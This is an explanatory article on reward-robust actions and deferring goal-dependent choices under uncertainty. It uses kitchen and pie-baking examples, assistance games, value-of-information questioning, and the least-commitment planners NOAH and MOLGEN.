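# Taking reward-robust actions first and postponing reward-dependent choices

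## What makes an action good under every candidate reward

Taking reward-robust actions first is a strategy for an assistant, human or machine, that has to start work before it knows exactly what someone wants. The assistant starts with the steps that help whatever the goal turns out to be, and postpones decisions that depend on the goal until it has learned more. Two simpler alternatives are to ask and wait for the answer, or to guess the goal and act on the guess. Versions of the idea are used in automated planning, robotics and machine learning, and most of the mathematics can be explained with an example set in a kitchen.

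A helper is cooking dinner for a friend. The friend wants risotto, pilaf or onion soup, but takes a phone call before saying which. All three dishes need onions and stock, so the helper can fetch those straight away. Measuring out rice helps with two dishes and does no harm to the third. Pouring all the stock over the rice starts either rice dish but leaves no stock for soup.

### States, actions and Q-values

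The usual model for a series of choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for each step, and a starting point. In the kitchen, a state is everything that matters about the situation, such as what is on the counter and in the pan, and an action is whatever the helper does in the next minute. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it can use the whole history and include random choices.

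A reward function scores situations or actions by how well they serve what the person wants. The helper has three candidate rewards, one per dish, and any of them may be the true one. The term is close to "candidate reward function" in Oh (2012), *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, which is about choosing a policy by its worst regret. Because the helper cannot see which candidate is true, its problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see something relevant and must work with a probability for each possibility. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this model from operations research into artificial intelligence. The unseen thing is often a fact about the world, such as where a robot is standing. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner,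 Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), the person and the assistant both see the state of the world but only the person sees the reward, which makes the problem a kind of assistance game.

To compare actions the helper needs numbers. Say that the right dish is worth 100 points, a wrong dish nothing, and each minute before dinner costs one point. Fetching the onions and stock takes a minute, and so does measuring the rice. After that either rice dish needs 18 more minutes. The soup needs no rice, but takes 19 minutes once the onions and stock are on the counter. Whichever dish it is, then, the whole job takes 20 minutes, and a helper who knew the answer from the start would score 80. Suppose also that both rice dishes start from the same rice with all the stock poured in at once, and differ only in what goes in at the end. (Risotto purists will object.)

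The Q-value, written Q*_R(s,a), is the total score from taking action a in state s and acting optimally for reward R from then on:

Q*_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (the average of V*_R(s′) over the possible next states s′)

Here V*_R(s′) is the largest Q-value available in state s′, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that gives later rewards less weight. The kitchen example needs no discounting because the task ends. The Q-values below count points from the action onward.

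| Situation | Action | Risotto | Pilaf | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fetch onions and stock | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Start | Measure rice | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Start | Wait a minute | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Everything on the counter | Wait a minute | 81 | 81 | 80 |
| Everything on the counter | Pour all the stock over the rice | 82 | 82 | −1 |

The −1 is the minute spent pouring, after which there is no soup to be had and the helper gives up.

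### Three grades of robustness

A reward-robust action is an action that is good under every candidate reward. How much that promises depends on the standard for "good".

Under the strictest standard, an action must be optimal for every candidate reward R, meaning Q*_R(s,a) = V*_R(s) for each R. Fetching the onions and stock meets this standard because it scores 80 in every column and no other action at the start scores more. A helper who finds such an action doesn't need to estimate which dish is more likely.

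Measuring the rice first fails that test by one point because it wastes a minute under the soup reward. It passes a looser test, which requires an action to be within some margin ε of optimal under every candidate reward, or Q*_R(s,a) ≥ V*_R(s) − ε for every R. Grand-Clément similarly defines ε-optimal policies as those whose return is within ε of the best return, but here a single action must stay within the margin for all the candidates at once. Someone has to choose ε, and a margin of one minute in a kitchen is easier to defend than a margin on a patient's blood pressure.

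The remaining standard compares an action only with doing nothing, rather than with the best action, and requires it to be better under every candidate reward. Whether measuring rice qualifies depends on what "better" means, because it beats waiting by a point for the two rice dishes but ties with it at 79 for the soup. Grand-Clément distinguishes two senses for policies that face several possible models. One policy Pareto dominates another if it does at least as well in every model and better in at least one, and it strictly dominates if it does better in all of them. Measuring rice Pareto dominates waiting but does not strictly dominate it. For a helper with a minute to fill, ordinary Pareto dominance seems the right standard.

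An action can be better than doing nothing under every candidate reward and still be a bad choice. If a pan on the stove is catching fire, laying the table is more useful than standing still, but the helper should be putting out the fire. The comparison also depends on what happens when the helper does nothing. If stock is already simmering, it will boil away while the helper stands still, so almost any action looks good by comparison.

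Whether an action qualifies depends on the list of candidates. If a fourth candidate is added, in which the friend would rather order a pizza, fetching onions wastes a minute under that candidate, so it is no longer optimal under all of them, only nearly optimal. If the candidates disagree enough, no action may qualify, as with a household robot that has no plan it knows to be acceptable. Whether an action qualifies also depends on how the actions are described. If the cupboard holds arborio for risotto and long-grain rice for pilaf, "measure the rice" splits into two actions, each useful for only one dish.

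A related idea in planning research is the landmark, a fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan for a goal. Onions on the counter are a landmark for all three dinners. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) covers programs that infer someone's goal by watching them. It weights each landmark by its uniqueness, the inverse of how often it occurs among the candidate goals. The onions would score 1/3, the measured rice 1/2, and a landmark for the soup alone 1. So the steps that are safest to take in advance are also the least informative to observe, since a helper who sees the friend reach for an onion can't tell from that which dinner is planned.

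### The answer that Q-values take for granted

Each column of the table assumes a different continuation. After fetching the onions, the helper cooks a perfect risotto in one column and a perfect soup in the other. It needs to know which column it is in to choose the right continuation. Q*_R is therefore the value of an action to a helper who will know the reward from the next step on, and this definition of robustness depends on that assumption.

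If the friend never gets off the phone, the helper has to guess a dish. The three are equally likely, so it scores 80 one time in three and −20 otherwise. That averages about 13, far below the 80 in each column. Fetching the onions is still the right first move, because every dish it might guess starts with that step.

Grand-Clément studies the opposite assumption, in which the agent knows only that the reward lies in some set, never observes it, and picks the policy with the best worst case. (*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls problems with an uncertain reward and known transitions "reward-robust MDPs", which is a different concept from a "reward-robust action".) The smallest example in the notes has one state and two actions. Under one reward function, the first action gives 1 each round and the second gives 0, and under the other these values are swapped. An agent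 that never observes its rewards can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin every round to choose its action. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected total discounted reward is 5, compared with 10 if it knew the reward function. An agent that observes its first reward needs to toss the coin only once, and its expected total is 9.5.

In the same example, the Q-value is 10 for the right action and 9 for the wrong one. By this measure, each action is within 1 of optimal under both rewards, so the choice hardly matters. But the worst-case shortfall is 5 for an agent that never learns the reward.

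The same assumption underlies QMDP, a shortcut for solving POMDPs that averages each action's Q-values over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) criticises QMDP and similar methods for acting as if uncertainty either cannot change or will vanish after the next action. It uses the tiger problem, in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of 0, opening the other door gives 100, and listening reveals where the tiger is but reduces the total reward by 1. Listening first yields 99, compared with an expected 50 for opening a door at random, yet Arora and colleagues conclude that these methods never listen.

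That looks too strong for QMDP. With the paper's own rewards, listening has an average Q-value of 99 (−1 for listening plus the 100 that follows), and QMDP does choose to listen. But it cannot distinguish listening from idling. If the agent could also stand still at no cost, standing still would have an average Q-value of 100. The agent would then stand in front of the doors forever, because QMDP computes values in each round as if the state will be known by the next. Sutton and Barto state the limit more carefully in the course slides *Partial Observability*, writing that QMDP cannot produce policies that act to gain information, although it can work surprisingly well.

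A helper that ranks its steps by Q-values alone has this weakness too. It will fetch the onions, measure the rice, and then wait as if the friend were always about to hang up and answer its question. That works if the answer is coming, but otherwise the helper needs a separate reason to go and knock on the friend's door.

### Doing the shared work and deferring the rest

The strategy has two parts, and a helper can easily follow one without the other. One helper might fetch the onions and stock, measure the rice, and then pour the stock over it because pilaf seems likely. This helper has done all the shared work but hasn't postponed the choice of dish. Another might sit at the kitchen table until the phone call ends, which keeps every dinner possible but gets no work done.

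The helper should defer a reward-dependent choice, one whose best option differs between candidate rewards. How to use the stock is such a choice here, since the soup needs it in one pot and the rice dishes need it in another. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example with more than two options. Alice's assistant has to book her a flight and can choose one that takes nine hours for $1, five for $2, two for $6 or one for $9. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually picked cheap ones. Each of the four is best for some way of trading money against time, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should keep all four as options and check with Alice before it books.

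They are just as clear that the assistant should not stop work. They point out that people would be unhappy with a household robot that would not bake a cake until it had learned how they want their walls painted. The robot has to act while uncertain and preserve its option value, meaning its ability to pursue any of the possible rewards once it knows more.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a rule for both taking robust actions and postponing reward-dependent ones. For each action, they compute how far its Q-value falls below that of doing nothing, counting any increase as zero, and average the falls over the candidate rewards to get the action's impact. Fetching and measuring have an impact of zero. Pouring the stock lowers the Q-value for soup from 80 to −1, a fall of 81, which averages to 27 over three equally likely dishes. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q-value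 after subtracting a penalty proportional to the impact. Earlier methods subtracted the penalty from the reward, which discouraged any plan that included a high-impact action. Subtracting it only when choosing each action lets the agent start such a plan and stop when the next action would destroy an option. For example, the kitchen helper can lay out everything for a pilaf and pause before pouring the stock.

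Operational researchers measure what a first commitment leaves open more crudely, by the share of acceptable end results still possible after it. Fetching leaves all three dinners possible, and pouring leaves two. This measure doesn't account for how likely each dinner is or how much is lost by waiting, and whether deferring is worthwhile depends on both.

### When waiting costs more than committing

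Q-values make waiting look like a small loss. Suppose everything is on the counter and the helper assigns some probability to soup. According to the table, pouring is better than waiting only if that probability is below about 1 in 80, because the values are calculated as if waiting took one minute and the helper then knew whether soup was wanted.

Now suppose the phone call ends ten minutes after the start. A helper that does the two minutes of shared work and then waits scores 72 for a rice dish or 71 for soup. A helper that pours at once scores 80 if the friend wants rice, because it loses no time. If the friend wants soup, it has spent ten minutes and has no dinner. The break-even chance of soup rises to about 1 in 11. Deferring is still better when the three dishes are equally likely, but a helper that is fairly sure of rice should start cooking.

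The loss from a wrong early action depends on how hard the action is to undo. If a shop sells stock and the round trip takes half an hour, a helper that poured wrongly can still serve soup, for a score of 41, and the break-even chance rises again to about 1 in 5. The pour is no more reversible than before, but the stock it used up can now be replaced. Turner and colleagues test their agents on a harsher case, a small grid world in which an agent on its way to a goal can push a crate into a corner, where no later action can get it out, whatever the designers turn out to have wanted.

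Waiting can do harm besides using up time. Materials can spoil, sometimes because of the shared work itself. If the helper takes the stock out of the freezer early, somebody has to use it soon. A deadline also limits how long the helper can wait. If the friend has to eat within 25 minutes of the start, a helper that waits ten minutes for the answer will serve dinner too late, at minute 28 or 29. It can postpone the choice until minute six and still make soup, or until minute seven if it is willing to give up the soup. After that it has to choose, even though the friend is still on the phone.

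## A robot that bakes a pie before it can ask which filling is wanted

One way to give a robot a reason to ask questions is to treat asking as an action that it can schedule along with the cooking. Rohin Shah and colleagues argue for this design in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), where one of their examples is baking a pie.

Alice wants a robot to bake her a pie, but she is at the office and the robot can't talk to her. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes it first, waits for Alice to get home, asks which filling she wants, and adds it. Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, discussed this example on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. He said these steps form one plan, even though some change the kitchen and one only gives the robot information.

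### The pie as an assistance game

Shah takes the model from earlier work, including a version in which an MDP has a hidden goal. The two-player version comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The game is an MDP with a set of states S, in which the human and the robot each have their own actions. The probability T of each next state depends on both players' actions, and the reward function depends on a parameter θ from a set Θ.

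The starting state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. In every round both players see the state, choose an action, see what the other did and receive the same reward.

In Alice's kitchen, θ is the filling she wants, which is apple, blueberry or cherry. The state records whether the crust is ready, what is in it and whether Alice is home. The robot has six actions: make the crust, wait, ask, or add one of the three fillings. Because Alice and the robot share a reward, both gain if the robot learns what she wants, so nobody has to add a separate bonus for curiosity.

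What the robot can learn depends on Alice's policy, written π^H(a^H | s, a^R, θ). This is the probability that she does a^H in state s, after the robot has done a^R, if she wants θ. The robot keeps a belief b(θ), a probability for each filling, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ π^H(a^H | s, a^R, θ) × b(θ)

Alice's action is evidence of which filling she wants only if she is more likely to take it for some fillings than for others. The robot learns nothing from her silence while she is at the office, because she would be silent whatever she wanted. Suppose she comes home carrying cherries, which she does on 60% of the days when she wants cherry pie and 10% of the days when she wants another kind. A robot that began with equal probabilities for three fillings should now assign cherry a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 75%.

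The same human behaviour can mean different things under different policies, so the robot needs a theory of how Alice behaves before it can infer anything from what she does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the human's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

### From the game to a POMDP

Suppose that Alice's policy is fixed. The robot can then treat her as part of its surroundings, much like the oven, and the game becomes a POMDP with one decision-maker. Its states are pairs (s, θ). The second half of the pair never changes and the robot never sees it. The probability that Alice does a^H and the world moves to s′ is

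P(s′, a^H | s, θ, a^R) = π^H(a^H | s, a^R, θ) × T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R)

After each step, the robot observes the next state s′ and the human's action a^H, and its reward depends on the hidden parameter θ. Asking a question is an ordinary action that leaves the kitchen unchanged and prompts the human to give a reply that depends on θ.

The scoring is the same as in the dinner example, with 100 points for the right pie and one point off for each step. Alice is away for the first two steps. She answers truthfully, and in this run she wants cherry.

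| Step | The robot's action | What it observes | Belief in apple, blueberry, cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make the crust | Alice is out | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2 | Wait | Alice comes home | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | Ask | "Cherry" | 0, 0, 1 |
| 4 | Add cherries and bake | A cherry pie | 0, 0, 1 |

The table shows one run, but the robot has to choose its plan before it knows which run it is in. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a conditional plan as an action together with a further plan for each thing the robot might observe next. Here the plan branches only after the robot asks its question, with one filling for each answer. It scores 96 whichever filling Alice wants. A plan to make the crust and add apple without asking scores 98 if she wants apple and −2 otherwise.

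The value of a plan at a given belief is the average of these scores, weighted by the belief. With equal probabilities, the crust-first plan is worth 96 and the apple plan about 31. The robot would have to be more than 98% sure of apple for guessing to be the better plan. Waiting at step 2 is worthwhile because the robot can then ask a question, and asking is worthwhile because the robot chooses the filling afterward. A ranking by Q-values leaves out this reason to ask.

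If Alice adapts her behaviour to how the robot will interpret it, the robot can no longer treat her as a fixed part of its environment, like the oven. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the problem still reduces to a POMDP, in which a coordinator gives the robot an action and gives Alice a rule assigning an action to each θ. This POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states, and some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

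The problem is slow to solve because Alice has many possible rules for answering the question. With three fillings and three possible replies, there are 3³ = 27 rules. Six of them give each filling its own word, and all six work equally well if the robot knows which one she is using, even if "apple" means cherry. With six fillings and six replies, there are 46,656 rules. Malik and colleagues avoid searching through them. Because Alice knows θ, their program can directly work out her best response to any plan the robot is considering. In their tests with two ingredients, the standard method took about 4 seconds for two recipes and 395 for three, and ran out of memory at four. Their method solved six recipes in about a third of a second.

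They also found a counterpart to making the crust first. In their cooking game, a human wants either a sandwich, which takes one unit of meat and two of bread, or a soup, which takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. She can't tell the robot which. Each player can prepare one unit per round. The optimal robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. In the same round, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, so the robot can infer the recipe from her choice. Doing nothing doesn't delay the sandwich, because either recipe then needs two more units, which the pair can prepare in the next round.

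The robot has more trouble inferring what a human wants when she ignores its need to learn. Malik and colleagues compare a version in which she picks at random among the ingredients useful to her, so bread or meat could mean either recipe. If the two recipes are equally likely, bread leaves a 40% chance of soup, and the robot is still unsure after five out of six first moves. The shared first step is the same in both versions, but here the robot may have to rely on shared steps for longer.

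### Learning first and acting afterwards

Shah contrasts assistance with reward learning, which uses two separate modules. One interacts with the person to estimate the reward, and this estimate can be a probability for each candidate reward. The other uses the estimate to choose actions that maximise expected reward. This is called two-phase reward learning, and the system asks no more questions once the second phase starts. The distinction concerns what a system does when it runs, and Shah points out that training on human feedback could produce either kind.

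Shah and his colleagues prove that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two restrictions. The game must have two phases, with all the communication in the first and all the robot's work in the second. It must also be communicative, which Turner and colleagues, following Shah's group, define to mean that the human's actions do not affect how the world changes.

The equivalence is easy to see once both restrictions are in place. The first phase can change only the robot's belief, so that belief is all it has to pass on. In the second phase no more evidence arrives and the belief stays fixed. The expected score of any policy is then the same as its score under a single average reward:

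R̄(s,a) = Σ_θ b(θ) × R_θ(s,a)

The robot can ignore its uncertainty and solve an ordinary MDP with R̄ as its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a robot that learns from a person's demonstration and then works alone.

In one example, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If the human's demonstration shows only that θ is below 1/3, the robot should act as though θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples, for an expected value of 75. If the demonstration shows that θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the average is 1/2 and the robot should make 50 of each. That mixture is worth 50 whatever θ is, so a two-phase robot can hedge, but it can't plan to find out more about θ.

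Alice's pie allows no such mixture. A two-phase robot has two options while she is at the office. It can end the learning phase at once, when it still assigns each filling a probability of one third. It will then correctly make the crust, but add a filling that is wrong two times in three. Or it can stay in the learning phase until Alice comes home, ask her, and then make the crust, in which case she gets the right pie one step later than necessary.

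In the crust-first plan, the robot acts, asks and acts again. A robot that switches only once from asking to acting cannot follow that order, whenever it switches. If it starts baking early, it takes the reward-robust action, but it cannot represent a reason to stop before the filling, because its model includes no later answer. Shah notes that a reward learner can plan for the worst case instead of the average, but doing so would not help here. The robot could do no better than choose a filling at random, and it would still be wrong two times in three.

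Alternating between learning and acting, say in turns of ten steps each, doesn't solve the problem because the two modules still don't communicate. Shah says that people often suggested this approach, so he and his colleagues named it interactive reward learning in order to explain the flaw. In the pie example, the acting module would make the crust on its first step and add a guessed filling on its second, without accounting for the next round of questions. With turns of a single step, it might stop before adding the filling, but only because its turn happened to end once the crust was made.

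### Questions that bear on the next steps

Joining the modules also affects which questions the robot asks and when. Shah illustrates this with a newly switched-on household robot. If it must first learn the owner's reward function, it may sensibly ask when they like to have dinner. Later it asks what colour they would paint the house, and then where they would want to hide if aliens landed from Mars. All three answers give information about θ. The learning module can't identify the last one as useless, because the other module predicts which situations will come up.

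A robot that combines planning and learning can postpone the question about Mars until a landing looks likely. It can value a question by how much the answer would improve its next actions, minus the penalty for asking. Once the crust is ready and Alice is home, guessing the filling is worth about 32 points from then on, while asking first is worth 98. Asking about house paint loses a point and doesn't affect the pie.

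The robot could ask about the filling at any time after Alice is reachable and before the filling goes in. If she were reachable from the start, asking immediately would be no worse with these numbers, but waiting can help because she may reveal the answer in the meantime. The cherries in her bag raise the robot's belief to only 75%, so it should still ask, since asking is worth the one-point penalty until the robot is 99% sure. A box of cherries marked "for the pie" might make the question unnecessary. A choice between butter and lard would have to be settled before the robot makes the crust.

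*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this sort of calculation to assistants that converse in ordinary language. On each turn, the program updates its belief about what the user intends, estimates the value of asking and of acting, and chooses between them after subtracting penalties. It looks only a limited distance ahead because solving the full POMDP is intractable. A short horizon can miss the value of waiting. In the pie example, when the crust is made and Alice is still out, a robot that looks one step ahead gains nothing by waiting, so it adds a filling. It has to look three steps ahead to include waiting, asking Alice and making the right pie in the same plan.

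### A short menu and an honest answer

Shah acknowledges that the argument assumes a lot. He and his colleagues ask mathematically whether an optimal agent would behave as people want, and leave aside how to build one. An exact agent has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and update them all as it watches her. That is trivial for three fillings. Turner and colleagues note that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-hard in general, so efficient exact methods are unlikely to exist for large problems, while MDPs can be solved efficiently. This is a practical argument for the two-phase design, even though that design handles the pie worse.

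The games that researchers solved were small. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), a few earlier studies used around ten or fewer reward parameters in small grid worlds, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. These studies show that the model can produce the right behaviour, but not that it will in a real kitchen.

The example also assumes that the robot starts with a complete list of the fillings Alice might want. If she wants pumpkin but the robot gave it a probability of zero, Bayes' rule can't raise that probability, whatever she does. If she says "pumpkin" and the robot thought that reply impossible, the update is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. Adding "something else" to the list would let the robot ask a follow-up question, but the crust it had already made would still be wasted if Alice wanted ice cream.

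The robot also has to be right about how Alice communicates. In the cooking game with four recipes, Malik and colleagues found that the pair made the correct dish more than 90% of the time when the human chose her actions to inform the robot. They made it about 70% of the time when she acted as if she were alone, and about 40% when she also chose imperfectly. In a navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how competent a robot expected its human teacher to be. Its regret was lowest when it expected her to be good but not perfect.

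Alice's spoken answer avoids most of this trouble if it is truthful. But she might say "apple" because she saw apples on the counter and didn't want to be a bother. If she names the filling she wants only 80% of the time, the crust-first plan is worth 76 instead of 96. A robot that takes her at her word will never notice the difference, because it is certain after one reply and has no reason to ask again.

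## Planning programs that put off every decision they could

The pie robot puts off the filling because it doesn't know which one Alice wants. Some planning programs of the 1970s also put off choices, even though their goals were fully specified. An early choice could clash with a later one, and the program then had to go back and redo everything in between. Waiting until there was a reason to choose avoided part of this work. *Planning with Constraints* (Stefik, 1981) describes this principle of least commitment as deferring decisions for as long as possible.

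Two early planning programs applied the principle to different decisions. NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti wrote at the research institute SRI, postponed ordering the steps of a plan. MOLGEN, which Mark Stefik wrote at Stanford, postponed choosing objects and recorded the requirements they had to meet.

### A ceiling, a ladder and one trip for paint

Suppose someone has to paint a ceiling and a ladder. They need the ladder to reach the ceiling and can't stand on it while its paint is wet, so they have to paint the ceiling first. *Planning and Problem Solving* (Cohen, 1982) uses this example to show how planners can go wrong when a request doesn't specify an order. HACKER, a slightly older planner, was built on the assumption that goals don't affect one another. It took them in an arbitrary order and repaired the plan afterwards. A planner that puts the ladder first has to backtrack, or return to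 an earlier choice and try another option. Trying every order is impractical for long plans, because even ten steps can be ordered in more than three and a half million ways.

*The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) points out that a plan doesn't have to be a sequence, even though people carry it out one step at a time. The paper's planning program, NOAH, stores a plan as a partial ordering, in which some pairs of steps have a fixed order and others have none. NOAH starts with vague steps and expands them into more detailed ones. For example, it expands "paint the ceiling" into fetching paint, fetching the ladder and applying the paint to the ceiling, and "paint the ladder" into fetching paint and applying it to the ladder. The fetching comes before the painting within each job, but NOAH adds no order between the jobs. The plan allows 20 of the 120 possible sequences of these five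 steps.

After each round of expansion, NOAH runs procedures called critics. One critic checks for steps that would destroy something another step needs. Painting the ladder would make it useless for reaching the ceiling, so this critic puts the ceiling first, which leaves eight possible sequences. Another critic checks for duplicate work and removes one of the two trips for paint, which leaves two sequences. The painter can fetch the paint and the ladder in either order, then paints the ceiling, then the ladder. NOAH leaves the order of the two fetches open because nothing depends on it.

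Merging the trips is right only if both jobs use the same paint. If the ceiling should be white and the ladder green, a program that describes both trips as "fetch paint" will merge them and leave the painter one tin short. Newer planners, especially those built for speed, still often produce redundant steps. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) reports two extreme cases, in which 50% of one planner's steps and 55% of another's were redundant on a particular kind of problem.

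NOAH could also solve a puzzle that simpler repairs could not. Block C sits on block A, with block B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Completing either half of the goal first blocks the other. If B goes onto C first, A is stuck at the bottom of the pile. If A goes onto B first, it has to come off again before B can move.

NOAH starts with the two halves unordered. Its conflict critic detects that putting A on B would cover B, which must be clear when it moves onto C, so B must move before A. Expanding the step "clear A" then adds a step that moves C out of the way. C's destination is still undecided, so NOAH writes in a placeholder. C must also be clear when it moves, so this step has to come before B is put on it. The resulting plan moves C off A, then B onto C, then A onto B, and NOAH reaches it without withdrawing an ordering.

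NOAH was less able to recover when it did choose badly. Cohen notes that a critic usually had only one correction available and that NOAH's ability to backtrack was limited. The programming blog My Secret Life as a Spaghetti Coder quotes Austin Tate, who wrote a successor called NONLIN, as objecting that some problems are unsolvable if a planner cannot undo decisions of this kind.

### Recording what an object has to be like

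Much of the difficulty in planning a laboratory experiment is choosing materials that work together. MOLGEN planned experiments that put a gene into bacteria so that they would produce a protein, which in Stefik's main example is rat insulin. The goal is a bacterium with a vector, a self-copying piece of DNA, that carries the rat-insulin gene. It leaves open which bacterium and which vector to use.

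MOLGEN first makes a vague plan to merge the gene with a vector and then merge the result with a bacterium. It refines the second merge into transformation, a procedure in which bacteria absorb vectors through their membranes. This works only if the bacterium and vector are compatible. MOLGEN adds this requirement to the plan as a constraint without yet choosing either one, because a compatible pair chosen at this point might turn out to be wrong for a later step.

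Simulating this step reveals a problem, because some bacteria always end up without the vector. MOLGEN adds a screening step in which an antibiotic kills those bacteria and spares the others. It doesn't choose the antibiotic yet, but it adds two more constraints, that bacteria with the vector must resist the antibiotic and that bacteria without the vector must not.

The program derives another constraint from these two. Both groups are the same type of bacterium and have the same chromosome, so the resistance gene must be on the vector, the only thing one group has and the other lacks. The rat-insulin gene doesn't confer resistance, so the original vector must already carry a resistance gene. A requirement on the antibiotic has narrowed the choice of vector before MOLGEN has chosen either, a step Stefik calls constraint propagation.

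Before any constraints were applied, there were 3,456 combinations of bacterium, vector, antibiotic, enzyme and linker (a small adapter for attaching the gene). Twelve constraints reduced these to 4, including the combination that geneticists had reported using in 1977. MOLGEN never had to record more than 21 combinations at once, because it considered each kind of object only when a constraint first involved it. The last constraint shows how requirements from different parts of the plan combine. It reduced the possible enzymes from 6 to 1, which also eliminated one of the four remaining vectors, although the constraint didn't involve that vector directly.

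These numbers come from one experiment. MOLGEN's knowledge base contained only one usable linker, which partly determined the answer in advance. Stefik says it would be misleading to call the program a useful aid for geneticists.

MOLGEN also needed a way to stop deferring. According to Cohen, it suspends a choice when it cannot rule out that the choice will interfere with later steps, and then looks for other work. New constraints may later settle the suspended choice. If the program runs out of other work first, it guesses, and backtracks if the guess causes trouble.

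### Open conditions, causal links and threats

Later planners combined both kinds of deferral more systematically in partial-order planning. Weld (1994), in *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*, calls the underlying method refinement, in which a planner gradually adds actions and constraints to a plan. As Linköping University's *The Partial Order Causal Link Search Space* (2019) explains, planners that work forward from the start or backward from the goal fix each action's position as soon as they add it. A partial-order planner can add an action and decide later where it goes.

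The procedure starts with two dummy steps. "Start" makes the initial facts true, and "Finish" needs the goals to be true. A condition that some step needs, but for which the plan has no provider yet, is an open condition. The planner repeatedly picks an open condition and finds a step that makes it true, either one already in the plan or a new one. It orders the provider before the step that needs the condition and records a causal link between them:

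provider —condition→ user

A new step usually adds open conditions of its own. The table shows how the planner works through the painting job. The planner starts with the ladder, even though the ladder has to be painted last.

| Open condition | Provider | New conditions or conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| The ladder is painted | New step: paint the ladder | Needs paint |
| There is paint for the ladder | New step: fetch paint | None |
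| The ceiling is painted | New step: paint the ceiling | Needs paint, a ladder in the room and a dry ladder |
| There is paint for the ceiling | Existing step: fetch paint | None |
| The ladder is in the room | New step: fetch the ladder | None |
| The ladder is dry | Start | Painting the ladder would make this false |

The fourth row has the same effect as NOAH's redundancy critic. The planner uses a step already in the plan to supply the paint, so it never adds a second trip.

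The last row contains a threat. A step threatens a causal link if it could make the link's condition false and the ordering allows it to fall between the provider and the user. Here, painting the ladder threatens the link from Start to painting the ceiling, whose condition is that the ladder is dry. The planner can repair a threat by moving the threatening step before the provider or after the user. Nothing can come before Start, so it puts painting the ladder after painting the ceiling. All the open conditions now have providers and no threats remain, so the plan is finished. It allows the same two sequences as NOAH's plan.

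If the planner has not yet chosen some objects, it can make another repair. Suppose there are several ladders, and the plan includes the steps "paint ladder x" and "stand on ladder y". The first step threatens the second only if x and y are the same ladder, so the planner can add the constraint x ≠ y and leave the two steps unordered. This repair, called separation, combines a constraint like MOLGEN's with an open order like NOAH's.

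The planner still makes commitments when it picks providers. It could also get a dry ladder by adding a new step, "leave the ladder overnight", so that the painter paints the ladder on Monday and the ceiling on Tuesday. If the planner chose that provider and the job had to be done by Monday evening, it would have to go back and choose Start instead. Least commitment reduces the number of arbitrary choices, but the planner still has to search among those that remain.

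### Whether the delay saves work

Postponing decisions saves more work the later a planner discovers its wrong choices. Suppose it faces ten decisions about order, each with two options, where only one combination works and it has no hint which. If each wrong choice causes a clash immediately, a planner that guesses needs 15 attempts on average, or one and a half per decision. If clashes appear only when the plan is complete, it has to try about 512 complete plans on average.

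Deferring decisions also makes a plan harder to check. A planner can check a single sequence by running through it and seeing what is true at each point, but in a partially ordered plan, what is true at a given point can depend on which of the permitted sequences someone follows. *Towards a Theory of Conflict Detection and Resolution in Nonlinear Plans* identifies the new problem with such plans as deciding whether every sequence they allow is correct. Causal links make this check manageable when the effects of actions don't depend on the situation. The painting plan has six links and four real steps, so the planner has 24 link-step pairs to check for threats, however many sequences the plan allows.

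The early evidence for deferral is favourable but thin. Sacerdoti (1981), in *Problem Solving Tactics*, writes that leaving subgoals unordered eliminates much of the usual backtracking, but gives no figures. Stefik's constraints were strong enough to reduce 3,456 combinations to 4, but he didn't run a program that made its choices early on the same problem, so we don't know how much longer it would have taken.

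Stefik does report one direct comparison, but of a different kind of delay. The planner STRIPS worked out every detail as it went, while Sacerdoti's version of it, ABSTRIPS, planned the important steps first and filled in the details later. ABSTRIPS was substantially more efficient on a series of block problems, and its advantage grew dramatically as the plans got longer. Stefik also mentions William Paxton's study of speech recognition, in which a hierarchical method did not necessarily do better than working from left to right.

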